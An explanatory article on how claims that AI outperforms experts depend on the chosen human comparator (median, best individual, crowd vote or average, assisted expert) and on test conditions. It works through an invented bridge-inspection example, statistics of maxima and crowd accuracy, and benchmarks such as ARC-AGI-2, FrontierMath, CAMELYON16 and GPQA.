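# Choosing the Human Comparator for Claims That AI Outperforms Experts

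## What is compared when an AI is said to outperform experts?

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms experts compares how well the system did a task with how well some people did it. In the famous early contests, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so the audience knew who the human competitors were. Researchers now compare AI systems with doctors, lawyers, programmers and forecasters, who are mostly anonymous, and published claims often don't mention the people compared. For example, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when to trust an AI's judgement over an expert's, states that AI systems "increasingly outperform human experts", though it refers readers to a critical review of such claims.

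An AI can do better than typical members of a profession but worse than the best ones, so headlines about whether it outperforms experts can contradict each other. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes some of the contradictory headlines about AI and human abilities to the fact that results depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test and the sample of people who took it.

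The *comparator* is the human performance that the AI's result is compared with. A *human baseline* is a narrower term for the result that human participants achieved on the same test or an equivalent one. A claim can have a comparator without a baseline, as when someone calls a system better than any human but nobody has tested humans.

### The parts of the claim

Anyone who claims that an AI outperforms experts has to choose five things: the task; the expert pool, from which the human participants come; the summary, which turns many people's results into one number; the conditions, such as time, tools and access to AI; and the scoring.

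In an invented test, an AI looks at 100 photographs of bridges and decides whether each bridge needs repair. Forty of them do. Seven engineers who specialise in bridge inspection take the same test, with one minute per photograph and nothing to consult. Crews later open up every bridge to establish its condition, and their findings become the reference answers, which are used to score both the AI and the engineers. The AI gets 84 right. The engineers get 74, 77, 79, 80, 82, 85 and 90. The median engineer gets 80, so a press release can truthfully say that the AI beats the experts. Each later row below changes only one part of this original comparison.

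| Part changed | Comparison | AI | Humans | Does the AI beat the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Median of seven specialists, one minute, no aids | 84 | 80 | Yes |
| Task | Only the 50 photographs of steel bridges | 37 | 41 | No |
| Expert pool | Seven senior inspectors | 84 | 87 | No |
| Summary | Best of the seven specialists | 84 | 90 | No |
| Summary | Majority vote of the seven | 84 | 92 | No |
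| Conditions | One hour per bridge, with maintenance records | 84 | 88 | No |
| Conditions | One minute, with the AI's answer on the screen | 84 | 86 | No |
| Scoring | Penalty points, missed defects weighted five to one (lower is better) | 56 | 36 | No |

Whether the AI outperforms the engineer can depend on how mistakes are scored. The AI's 16 mistakes are 10 missed defects and 6 false alarms. The engineer with 80 right missed 4 defects and raised 16 false alarms. If all mistakes count equally, the AI does better, with 16 mistakes to the engineer's 20. If a missed defect is five times as bad as a false alarm, the engineer does better, because the AI's penalty is 10 × 5 + 6 = 56 and the engineer's is 4 × 5 + 16 = 36. The right weighting depends on what happens to neglected bridges, so it can't be determined from test scores.

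A different pool can also make the AI rank higher. If the testers had recruited general civil engineers with scores between 60 and 81, the AI would have beaten all of them. The dispute over which percentile OpenAI's GPT-4 reached on the American bar exam was largely about which test-takers to compare it with.

Real tests vary in the same ways, sometimes within one row of a results table. SuperGLUE, a 2019 set of ten English natural language understanding (NLU) tasks, has a leaderboard with a row for "human baselines". By 2023 the best systems scored higher than that row on six of the ten tasks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the sources of the human scores. On a task about word meanings, the human score of 80% was an average of individual scores. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another,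 the 93.6% came from a majority vote over five people's answers to each item. The same row therefore compared the systems with a typical individual on one task and a small group on another. On most tasks the humans were crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. On almost all tasks, the humans answered only a fraction of the items that the systems answered, as few as 3% in one case.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can interpret sensor data from industrial machines, is more explicit about its choices. Its comparator was one expert with a purpose-built analysis toolkit, because the aim was to measure what a competent engineer can get out of the data with normal instruments, rather than by reading rows of numbers unaided. The expert scored 0.917 out of 1 on a sample of 60 items. At the first two levels of the test, the expert scored above 0.96 and the best model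 scored 0.68. At the third level, which had only ten items in the sample, the expert scored 0.625 and at least one model did better. Whether the expert outperformed every model therefore depended on the task. Because only one expert was tested, it is unclear whether 0.917 is typical of such engineers.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, which summary statistic the report uses, and what resources the participants could consult.

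### Four comparators and their questions

The *median expert* is the person in the middle when the pool is ranked by performance. Comparing an AI with the median expert only roughly indicates whether it would do better than the person who would otherwise do the job, because that person may be well below the median or may not exist. *The Best Available Human Standard*, from business-school professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, addresses this question more directly by comparing the best AI available at a particular moment and place with the best human available there. In a district with no bridge engineer, the alternative may be a road foreman, and 84 out of 100 is then an excellent result.

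Comparing an AI with the *best individual*, the top performer in the pool, tests whether it exceeds what any person has shown. A positive result is very informative about the system's capability but less useful to an employer, who cannot hire the country's best inspector for every bridge. "Best" can mean the person with the most skill or the person with the highest score on one test. The engineer who scored 90 may have been lucky that day. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way for Google DeepMind to measure how close systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They place a system at a percentile of a human sample. They note that beating the sample's maximum would be a stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

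An *aggregated crowd* is one answer computed from many people's answers, by vote, mean or median. Comparing an AI with this answer tests whether it outperforms a group whose members answer separately, but not whether it outperforms a team that discusses each photograph. In the invented example, the seven engineers' combined vote scored 92, higher than any of them scored alone. This can happen because different engineers make different mistakes, and the others outvote them.

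An *assisted expert* may use reference works, software, colleagues or AI, and anyone who claims that an AI outperforms one has to name the aids. This comparison tests whether the AI exceeds what people can do with every available aid. The result can become outdated because new aids keep appearing. If the aids include the AI under test, the comparison is between the AI alone and a person using the same AI.

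Assistance is a test condition, whereas median, best and crowd are ways to summarise results, so a tester can combine them by taking the median of assisted experts or letting assisted experts vote. The comparators also have no fixed order from weakest to strongest. In the invented test, the median specialist scored 88 with an hour and the maintenance records, below the best unaided specialist's 90.

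All of these comparisons concern average accuracy. But oversight, which is people's ability to detect and then correct or stop an AI's wrong outputs or actions, depends on whether someone spots a particular error. The engineer who got 80 photographs right is less accurate than the AI overall, but could still be right on 11 of the 16 that the AI got wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgements, reports human accuracy separately for cases where the AI was correct and cases where it was wrong.

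### The comparators inside well-known definitions

Definitions of advanced AI also contain comparators. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which humans. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine such definitions and proposes its own graded scheme. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults", an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans".

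The comparison depends on who counts as "skilled". Morris and colleagues mean adults who possess the relevant skill. For English writing, their example, this is everyone literate and fluent in English, a far larger group than professional writers. A system at the "Expert" level would have to write better than nine in ten fluent adults, but the median journalist might still write better than the system. Morris and colleagues do not always apply this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with the general public rather than the 90th percentile of people who can draw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for adjudicating claims about AGI, gives the scheme only partial credit on this point because the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

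Morris and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the humans in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools. They lean towards allowing whatever is realistic for the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they may prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. They set no time limit for the humans. Their percentiles rank individuals, so a system could outperform 100% of humans individually and still lose to a vote among seven of them.

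A definition can specify what help the human comparator may use. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, dated the arrival of AGI to the first system able to pass a Turing test in which judges try hard to distinguish it from a top-5% human with "access to experts on various topics". Other definitions use a weaker comparison group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Both they and Morris and colleagues refer to a 99th percentile, but a system at that level in Burnell's sample has outperformed 99% of a cross-section of educated adults, few of whom specialise in the subject being tested.

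The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, uses the best individual humans as the comparator, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He adds that companies and the scientific community do not qualify as superintelligences. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. He leaves open whether a superintelligence has to outperform such groups, and how much time and which tools the best brains may have. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with his later book, keeps "the best human brains" as the comparator. He also counts notepads, spreadsheets and visualization software among the aids that boost people's effective intelligence, so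 people who have these tools are harder to outperform. In the book, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, a superintelligence is one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. This definition omits "best" and does not specify which humans are meant.

The most exact of these definitions comes from a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports what a standing panel predicted in April and May 2026. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.) The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks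 in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. This bar is well above the "Expert" level of Morris and colleagues, although both use the 90th percentile, because the survey measures the percentile among professionals.

The panel's definition also fixes the comparator at 2025 performance, so later gains by human workers do not make the standard harder to meet. It does not specify whether the 2025 employee uses that year's software and AI assistants. It caps the AI's cost but sets no time limit for the AI or the employee, and it compares the AI with individual employees, although teams do much professional work. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, forecast 2050 as the year. Yet a footnote to the same article describes the event as a commercial system outperforming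 "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under that best-individual comparator, how much later than 2050 the date would fall depends on how far a profession's top performers exceed its 90th percentile.

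## How far apart are the median expert, the best expert and a crowd?

The gap between a profession's best and median members depends on how much members differ in skill and how many there are. It also depends on how testers identify the best member, because test scores are partly luck. A hypothetical pool of 20 experts is enough to quantify these effects.

The experts judge yes-or-no cases, such as whether a bridge needs repair. An expert's *true accuracy* is the share of cases the expert would get right over an endless series. In this pool, true accuracy follows a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the experts are between 65% and 75%. The testers can't observe true accuracy, so they give each expert 100 cases and count the right answers. For someone with a true accuracy of 70%, the score varies from test to test with a standard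 deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. This *sampling error* is almost as large as the spread in true accuracy between the experts.

### The best expert and the top score

Sampling error hardly affects the median. Lucky and unlucky scores roughly cancel in the middle of the pool, so the median true accuracy and the median test score are both about 70%.

The best expert's expected score comes from a standard calculation, the expected maximum of *n* draws. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The chance that all *n* independent draws fall below x is then Φ(x)ⁿ, which gives the distribution of the largest draw. For 20 draws, the largest is on average 1.87, so the best of the 20 experts is expected to score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 70 + 1.87 × 5 = 79.3%.

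The top score is higher still, because scores vary with both skill and luck. The two variances add up to 5² + 4.6² ≈ 46, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The expected top score is 70 + 1.87 × 6.8 ≈ 82.7%.

The top scorer is usually less accurate than that score suggests. Skill accounts for 25 of the 46 units of variance, or 54%, so on average only 54% of the top scorer's 12.7-point lead reflects skill. The top scorer's expected true accuracy is therefore 70 + 0.54 × 12.7 = 76.9%, and testers who gave this person 100 new cases should expect a score of about 77, not 83. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. People selected for an extreme result tend to get a less extreme one the next time, because their luck doesn't carry over. The top scorer's expected accuracy is also below the best expert's true accuracy of 79.3%, because somebody else often gets the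 top score.

An AI with a true accuracy of 78% then has a different result against each bar:

| Human bar, pool of 20 | Expected value | AI with 78% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 70.0% | Ahead |
| True accuracy of the top scorer | 76.9% | Ahead |
| True accuracy of the best expert | 79.3% | Behind |
| Top score on 100 cases | 82.7% | Behind |

So the AI would probably score below the top expert score even though it is more accurate than the person who achieved it. The AI's score also has a sampling error of about 4 points on 100 cases, so a single test could easily change whether it ranks above or below the best experts. With a longer test of 1,000 cases per expert, the expected top score falls to 79.7% and the top scorer's expected true accuracy rises to 79.0%, so the testers' definition of "best" matters much less.

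The best expert in a larger pool tends to be harder to beat, even if the pool's members are no better on average, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone with an unusually high score.

| Experts in the pool | True accuracy of the best expert | Top score on 100 cases | True accuracy of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.8% | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 87.0% | 79.2% |

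The AI, at 78%, scores higher than all three versions of the best expert in a pool of five, but lower than all three in a pool of 100. So a claim that an AI is "better than the best expert" means little without the number of experts tested.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions that scores AI systems partly on how many actions they need compared with people. The baseline for each level was originally the second-best human player, which partly rewarded lucky guesses. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early choice made without the necessary information could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, therefore replaced the second-best player with the median player on each level. Together with a change to the cap on each level's score, this raised scores by only about half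 a percentage point. A score of 100% still does not represent a typical person's performance, because many testers never finished a game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The median is a good comparator for whether an AI could replace a typical practitioner, because a few brilliant or lucky people hardly affect it and testers can estimate it from a modest sample. But it doesn't show how many experts are better than the AI. In the example, about 5.5% of experts have a true accuracy above the AI's 78%, or about 550 people in a profession of 10,000. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead of 5, the median would still be 70%, but about 2,100 people would be more accurate than the AI. Anyone able to consult one of them would get less accurate answers by using the AI.

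Only a comparison with the best individual can support a claim about the limits of human ability, and that person is hard to find. If skill were normally distributed even at the extremes, the best of 10,000 experts would have a true accuracy of about 89%, ten points above the best of 20. But real skill may not follow that distribution so far from the middle, and testers rarely recruit thousands of experts. It is sounder to select people on past results and then test them on new cases, which removes the luck of the first test from the comparison. Even then, the result applies only to the best people the testers found.

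### What a vote adds

In the classic demonstration that a group can be very accurate, about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906. Francis Galton found that their median guess was 1,207 pounds, while the true weight was 1,198. Boston University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Prediction Markets* retells the story but adds that a crowd is not generally guaranteed to judge better than an individual. Whether it does depends on how good its members are and how similar their mistakes are.

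Suppose nine experts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, vote on a yes-or-no case, and their mistakes are independent, so one expert's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right answers are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, which add up to about 90%. The majority vote of nine ordinary experts would then beat the best of the 20 by more than ten points, and also the AI with 78%.

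Real experts read the same textbooks and find the same cases confusing, so they share some mistakes. Suppose that on half the cases all nine share a single judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. The vote is then right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80% of cases, barely ahead of the best individual. Even an unlimited number of voters could reach only 85%, because they would still share their mistakes on half the cases. The combined vote of the seven bridge engineers in the earlier example scored 92 out of 100, but would have scored about 97 if their mistakes had been independent.

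The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 analysis of independent votes also shows that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse. If nine independent experts are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 27% of the time. This can happen within a profession that is accurate overall, on the kind of case that most of its members misunderstand.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member when skills are very unequal. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and all three make independent mistakes, the majority is right only about 79% of the time, because the two weaker experts outvote the strong one too often. A crowd does better than its best member when the members are similarly skilled and make different mistakes.

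### What an average adds

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and a crowd forecast can be the mean of these. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The average of these errors over many questions is the *Brier score*.)

Call the individual forecasts f, their mean c and the outcome y. Each person's error splits into two parts:

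f − y = (f − c) + (c − y)

Squaring both sides gives:

(f − y)² = (f − c)² + (c − y)² + 2(f − c)(c − y)

The next step is to average over all the forecasters. The last term disappears, because the differences between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. What remains, after rearrangement, is:

(c − y)² = average of (f − y)² − average of (f − c)²

The squared error of the mean forecast is the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of 0.117. The variance of the forecasts is 0.027. The mean forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.090.

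Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Crowd error equals average error minus diversity, and *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) states that this guarantees the mean is at least as good as a forecaster picked at random. The same guarantee holds for many other measures of error. But the crowd can still do worse than its best member. In the example, the person who said 0.9 had an error of 0.01, far below the crowd's 0.090. The mean beats the best member only if the variance of the forecasts is larger than the gap between the average error and the best member's error. Here the variance was 0.027 and the gap was 0.107.

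On a single yes-or-no question, the mean forecast can never beat the forecaster who was closest to the outcome. Over many questions, it can beat every forecaster if different people are closest on different questions. Suppose Ann says 0.9 and Ben 0.5 about one event, then Ann says 0.5 and Ben 0.9 about another, and both events happen. Ann and Ben each have an average squared error of 0.13. Their mean forecast is 0.7 both times, which beats them both with an average squared error of 0.09.

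Recruiting people simply because they disagree can make a crowd less accurate, because in the formula someone with wild forecasts increases the average error as well as the variance. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, disputes the common inference that the formula gives individuals a reason to be modest and adopt the group's view. A forecaster who has good evidence of being better than the others may do better alone. The formula doesn't show whether that evidence is good, because it compares the group's mean forecast with a typical member's.

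Shared mistakes limit the accuracy of averages, as they do for votes. Page gives the expected squared error of an average of *n* estimates as the square of their shared bias, plus 1/n times their average variance, plus (n − 1)/n times their average covariance. Covariance measures how far the errors move together. As the crowd grows, the variance term shrinks toward zero, but the bias and nearly all of the covariance remain. If there is no bias and the average covariance is half the average variance, the expected squared error for nine people is only about 11% higher than for an unlimited crowd.

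A crowd is a fair bar for an AI that would replace an institution that already combines judgements. Examples of combined judgements include the median of several superforecasters' predictions, the combined forecast of a team of bots and a pooled diagnosis from several doctors. The objection to using this bar for routine work is that the crowd may never exist, since no one pays nine inspectors to look separately at every bridge. Losing to a hypothetical crowd still shows that the humans had information between them that the AI failed to use.

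### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table listed two human scores, 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a "human panel" of at least two people. Public AI systems scored in single digits at the time, so it made no difference which human score they were compared with.

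The 100% comes from the way the designers chose the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 407 members of the public worked alone for 90 minutes and received $5 for each puzzle they solved. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. The figure therefore means that someone can solve each puzzle, which matters for showing that the test is fair. It is not the result of a vote or any individual's score, so it doesn't show that one person can solve them all.

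*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another LessWrong post, makes this criticism, and its author knows of no one who has scored 100%. On the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score AI systems, the author estimates from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, which would put the average at 53% or lower. Other ways of averaging give higher results. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that didn't qualify. After selection, the figure is 66% across all attempts, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The post's author suspects that the 75% mostly reflects easier puzzles in the public training set.

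The launch table also compared different kinds of human score within one row. It listed the human panel at 98% on the older ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. According to the post, the 98% was the score of a single person, the better of two who tried all 100 private puzzles. The two figures therefore don't show that the new puzzles were easier for people, and the averages in the same table fell from 64.2% to 60%.

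Luck affects which puzzles are selected, much as it affects which people are. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, at least two of nine independently drawn testers will solve it about 26% of the time. Some very hard puzzles will have qualified this way. Adding testers would also make it easier to find two solvers. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of ARC-AGI-1, found that 98.8% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one of about ten online participants, and predicted that the share would rise with more participants or more attempts.

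AI systems have since far exceeded the human average of 60%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which is still below the panel's 100%, the highest possible score. The LessWrong post had suggested that some puzzles might have several equally valid answers, which would keep even a perfect solver below 100%, and its author predicted that no system would score above 95%. The newer scores make it unlikely that many puzzles are ambiguous in this way, so the low human average mostly reflects how hard people found the puzzles in the time they had.

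### FrontierMath: between the average team and all the teams

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2025 Epoch held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to obtain a human baseline. About forty subject specialists and exceptional undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and their own code, but not generative AI. Epoch compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then one of the best systems on the benchmark.

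Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the AI solved 22% of the problems. The average team solved 19%, the best team 26%, and the eight teams combined about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The AI therefore outperformed the average team, but not the best team or the eight teams combined.

These gaps are only a few problems wide. The AI solved five, the best team six, and the eight teams together eight. Epoch considers the AI and the average team roughly on par. The best team's lead is also weak evidence that it was the most skilled, because if all eight teams had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a spread about as wide as the actual range of three to six problems.

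The teams' average score is probably too low for a properly staffed team, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined score gives the humans eight tries at each problem, so it is probably too high. Epoch's estimate for the competition is between the two, at around 20–30%.

Epoch then tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of the hardest problems. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch doubts that the adjustment is reliable, so the 52% estimate is doubtful too.

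Later AI systems have scored far above all of these figures. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3, the benchmark's main set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score as 97.6% on Tier 4, a set of even harder problems. The comparison with the teams is not exact, because they competed on a small selection from an older version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Still, 87% is 35 points above even the 52%, so the corrections seem unlikely to explain the difference. These results don't show whether the same people would come closer with days instead of hours, as each team had only about 12 minutes per problem.

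### One AI against many people

The combined score in the FrontierMath competition gave humans eight chances at each problem, one per team, while the AI had one. On ARC-AGI-2, each person and each AI has two attempts at a puzzle, but the nine or ten people trying it had up to 20 attempts between them. If humans can pool their successes, it seems fair to let the AI pool several runs. The same objection applies in reverse when a developer compares the pooled result of many AI runs with one person working alone.

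Extra runs help a model solve more problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. Each run solved six problems (13%), and together they solved eight (17%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later test in which ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4, equal to the score of the separate GPT-5.4 Pro model.

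Repeated runs of a single model differ from a crowd of people because they come from the same training, so they are likely to share more of their mistakes than people with different educations and specialities do. Four of GPT-5 Pro's six problems were the same in both runs. Extra runs can still improve accuracy, though. Suppose that the AI with a true accuracy of 78% gives the same answer in all nine runs on 90% of cases, and makes independent mistakes on the rest. A majority vote of the nine runs would be right about 80% of the time. That is as accurate as the nine experts who share their judgement on half the cases, whereas a single run would be less accurate than those experts.

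Another reply is that counting a problem as solved when any of several people or runs solved it assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. The scorer can, by checking the reference answers, but a user usually doesn't have them. Pooled successes therefore show what is possible for a group, whereas a vote or an average produces an answer the user could act on.

The number of people and runs should therefore match the claim. If a company will run the AI once in place of one employee, the test should compare one run with one person. If the company can cheaply run the AI nine times and take a vote, comparing nine runs with one person is also fair, provided the testers include the cost and choose the final answer without looking at the reference answers. Testing a claim that an AI is better than people at combining what they know requires a vote among the AI's runs and a vote among the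 people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers for a brief justification if they summarise the human results with a measure other than the mean or the one they used for the AI.

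## What changes when the experts get time, tools and AI help?

In the invented bridge test, an hour per bridge and the maintenance records raised the median specialist's score from 80 to 88, above the AI's 84. But the longer test added both time and records, so it doesn't show how much each helped. To find out, the testers would also have to give the specialists an hour per bridge with only the photographs.

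### Scores over time

Suppose that, with the photographs alone, the median specialist gains one point whenever the time per photograph doubles. After t minutes, the specialist's score is then:

80 + log₂ t

The specialist's score is 80 after one minute, 84 after 16 minutes and about 86 after an hour. Time therefore accounts for about six of the eight extra points, and the records for the other two. If the AI answers within seconds and gains nothing from further time, its score stays at 84, so it scores higher than the specialist under any limit shorter than 16 minutes and lower under any longer one.

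More time can help an AI too, for example if it runs several times and takes a vote. If each doubling of the time adds a quarter of a point, the AI's score is 84 + 0.25 log₂ t. The specialist then catches up when 0.75 log₂ t = 4, after about 40 minutes instead of 16. Real curves also flatten out eventually, and if the specialist never got above 83, no time limit would change the winner. A test with a single time limit can't distinguish between these possibilities.

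CAMELYON16, a contest held in 2015 and 2016, compared algorithms with pathologists who had very different amounts of time. The task was to detect cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 129 tissue slides. According to *Diagnostic Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms*, eleven pathologists examined the slides in a flexible two-hour session, or less than a minute per slide, and one worked without a time limit. The Daily Star's *Artificial intelligence (AI) could help detect lymph node metastases* reports that this pathologist took 30 hours, or about 14 minutes per slide.

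The contest's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random slide with cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a random slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, a review article, lists 0.994 for the best algorithm, 0.810 for the pathologists with a time limit and 0.966 for the one without. The top five algorithms averaged 0.960, about level with the pathologist who had no time limit. Extra time may have changed the result from "better" to "comparable", but it didn't clearly reverse it. Even this is uncertain, because that pathologist was not one of the eleven who were timed and may have been more skilled. Timed coding experiments, in which programmers and AI systems attempt the same task under several time limits, show more directly how performance changes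 with time.

Extra time helps only if people can use it productively. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and the others had only ordinary web resources. All participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes. The scores of those with LLMs improved over time on most tests, while the scores of those without hardly changed. A longer time limit would therefore have favoured the people with LLMs.

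### Four ways to match the conditions

Giving the experts and the AI equal time makes sense when a decision has a deadline, as it may during an operation. Otherwise it can force experts to work in a way they never would. *Deep Learning Models for Histopathological Classification of Gastric and Colonic Epithelial Tumours* describes a model that took 5 to 30 seconds to classify an image of stomach tissue. The testers therefore gave 23 pathologists 30 seconds for each of 45 images, and the pathologists also had to work without their usual microscopes. Their average accuracy was 85.9%, and the model's was 95.6%. Matching the AI's time to the experts' can also distort the comparison, because a computer given an hour for one photograph could run the AI thousands of times.

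Matching by cost gives both sides the same budget. If an engineer costs $60 an hour and the AI costs five cents per photograph, the engineer gets three seconds for each photograph. If the engineer instead gets an hour per photograph, the AI gets 1,200 runs on it. A buyer choosing between them wants to know which is more accurate for the money. But a price cut could change the winner even if neither got better at judging bridges. The price of an answer also leaves out the cost of checking it and the damage from mistakes.

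A tester interested in judgement may prefer to show the engineer and the AI the same photographs and nothing else, so that a difference in their scores can't come from one of them having seen the maintenance records. However, the AI has already learned from an enormous amount of text, while an engineer without reference works has only memory, so letting the engineer search the web arguably makes their information more equal. Experts may also need the same information in a different form, which is why the expert in *FactoryBench* had an analysis toolkit.

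The last option is to let each side use whatever it would use in real work. This mixes the effects of time, tools and information, so it can't explain why one side won. Testers can also disagree about what real work is like. The organisers of CAMELYON16 meant the two-hour session to simulate routine practice, yet a hospital pathologist who is unsure about a slide can spend longer on it or order another stain. Real-work conditions are still the best basis for an employer deciding whether to replace people with an AI, provided somebody has measured how those people work. For a claim about reasoning ability, giving both sides the same information is better.

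### Experts and non-experts with web access

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, intended to be impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing gives 25%, so time and search made up for very little of the missing expertise.

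AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, and the 65% is not a baseline for it. The designers included a question in Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it were right and most of the non-experts were wrong. Those experts therefore score 100% on Diamond, but new experts would do worse. If every expert had an independent 65% chance on every question, both experts would be right on about 42% of the questions, and a third expert would still get only 65% of those right. But some questions are easier than others, and requiring two correct answers favours questions that experts find easier, so a third expert should score between 65% and 100%. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and later models have improved substantially.

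The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. A random guess on a five-statement question would be fully right only one time in 32, so scores are much lower than on GPQA. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues, and averaged 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues cite the test's 2025 results, in which the leading model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

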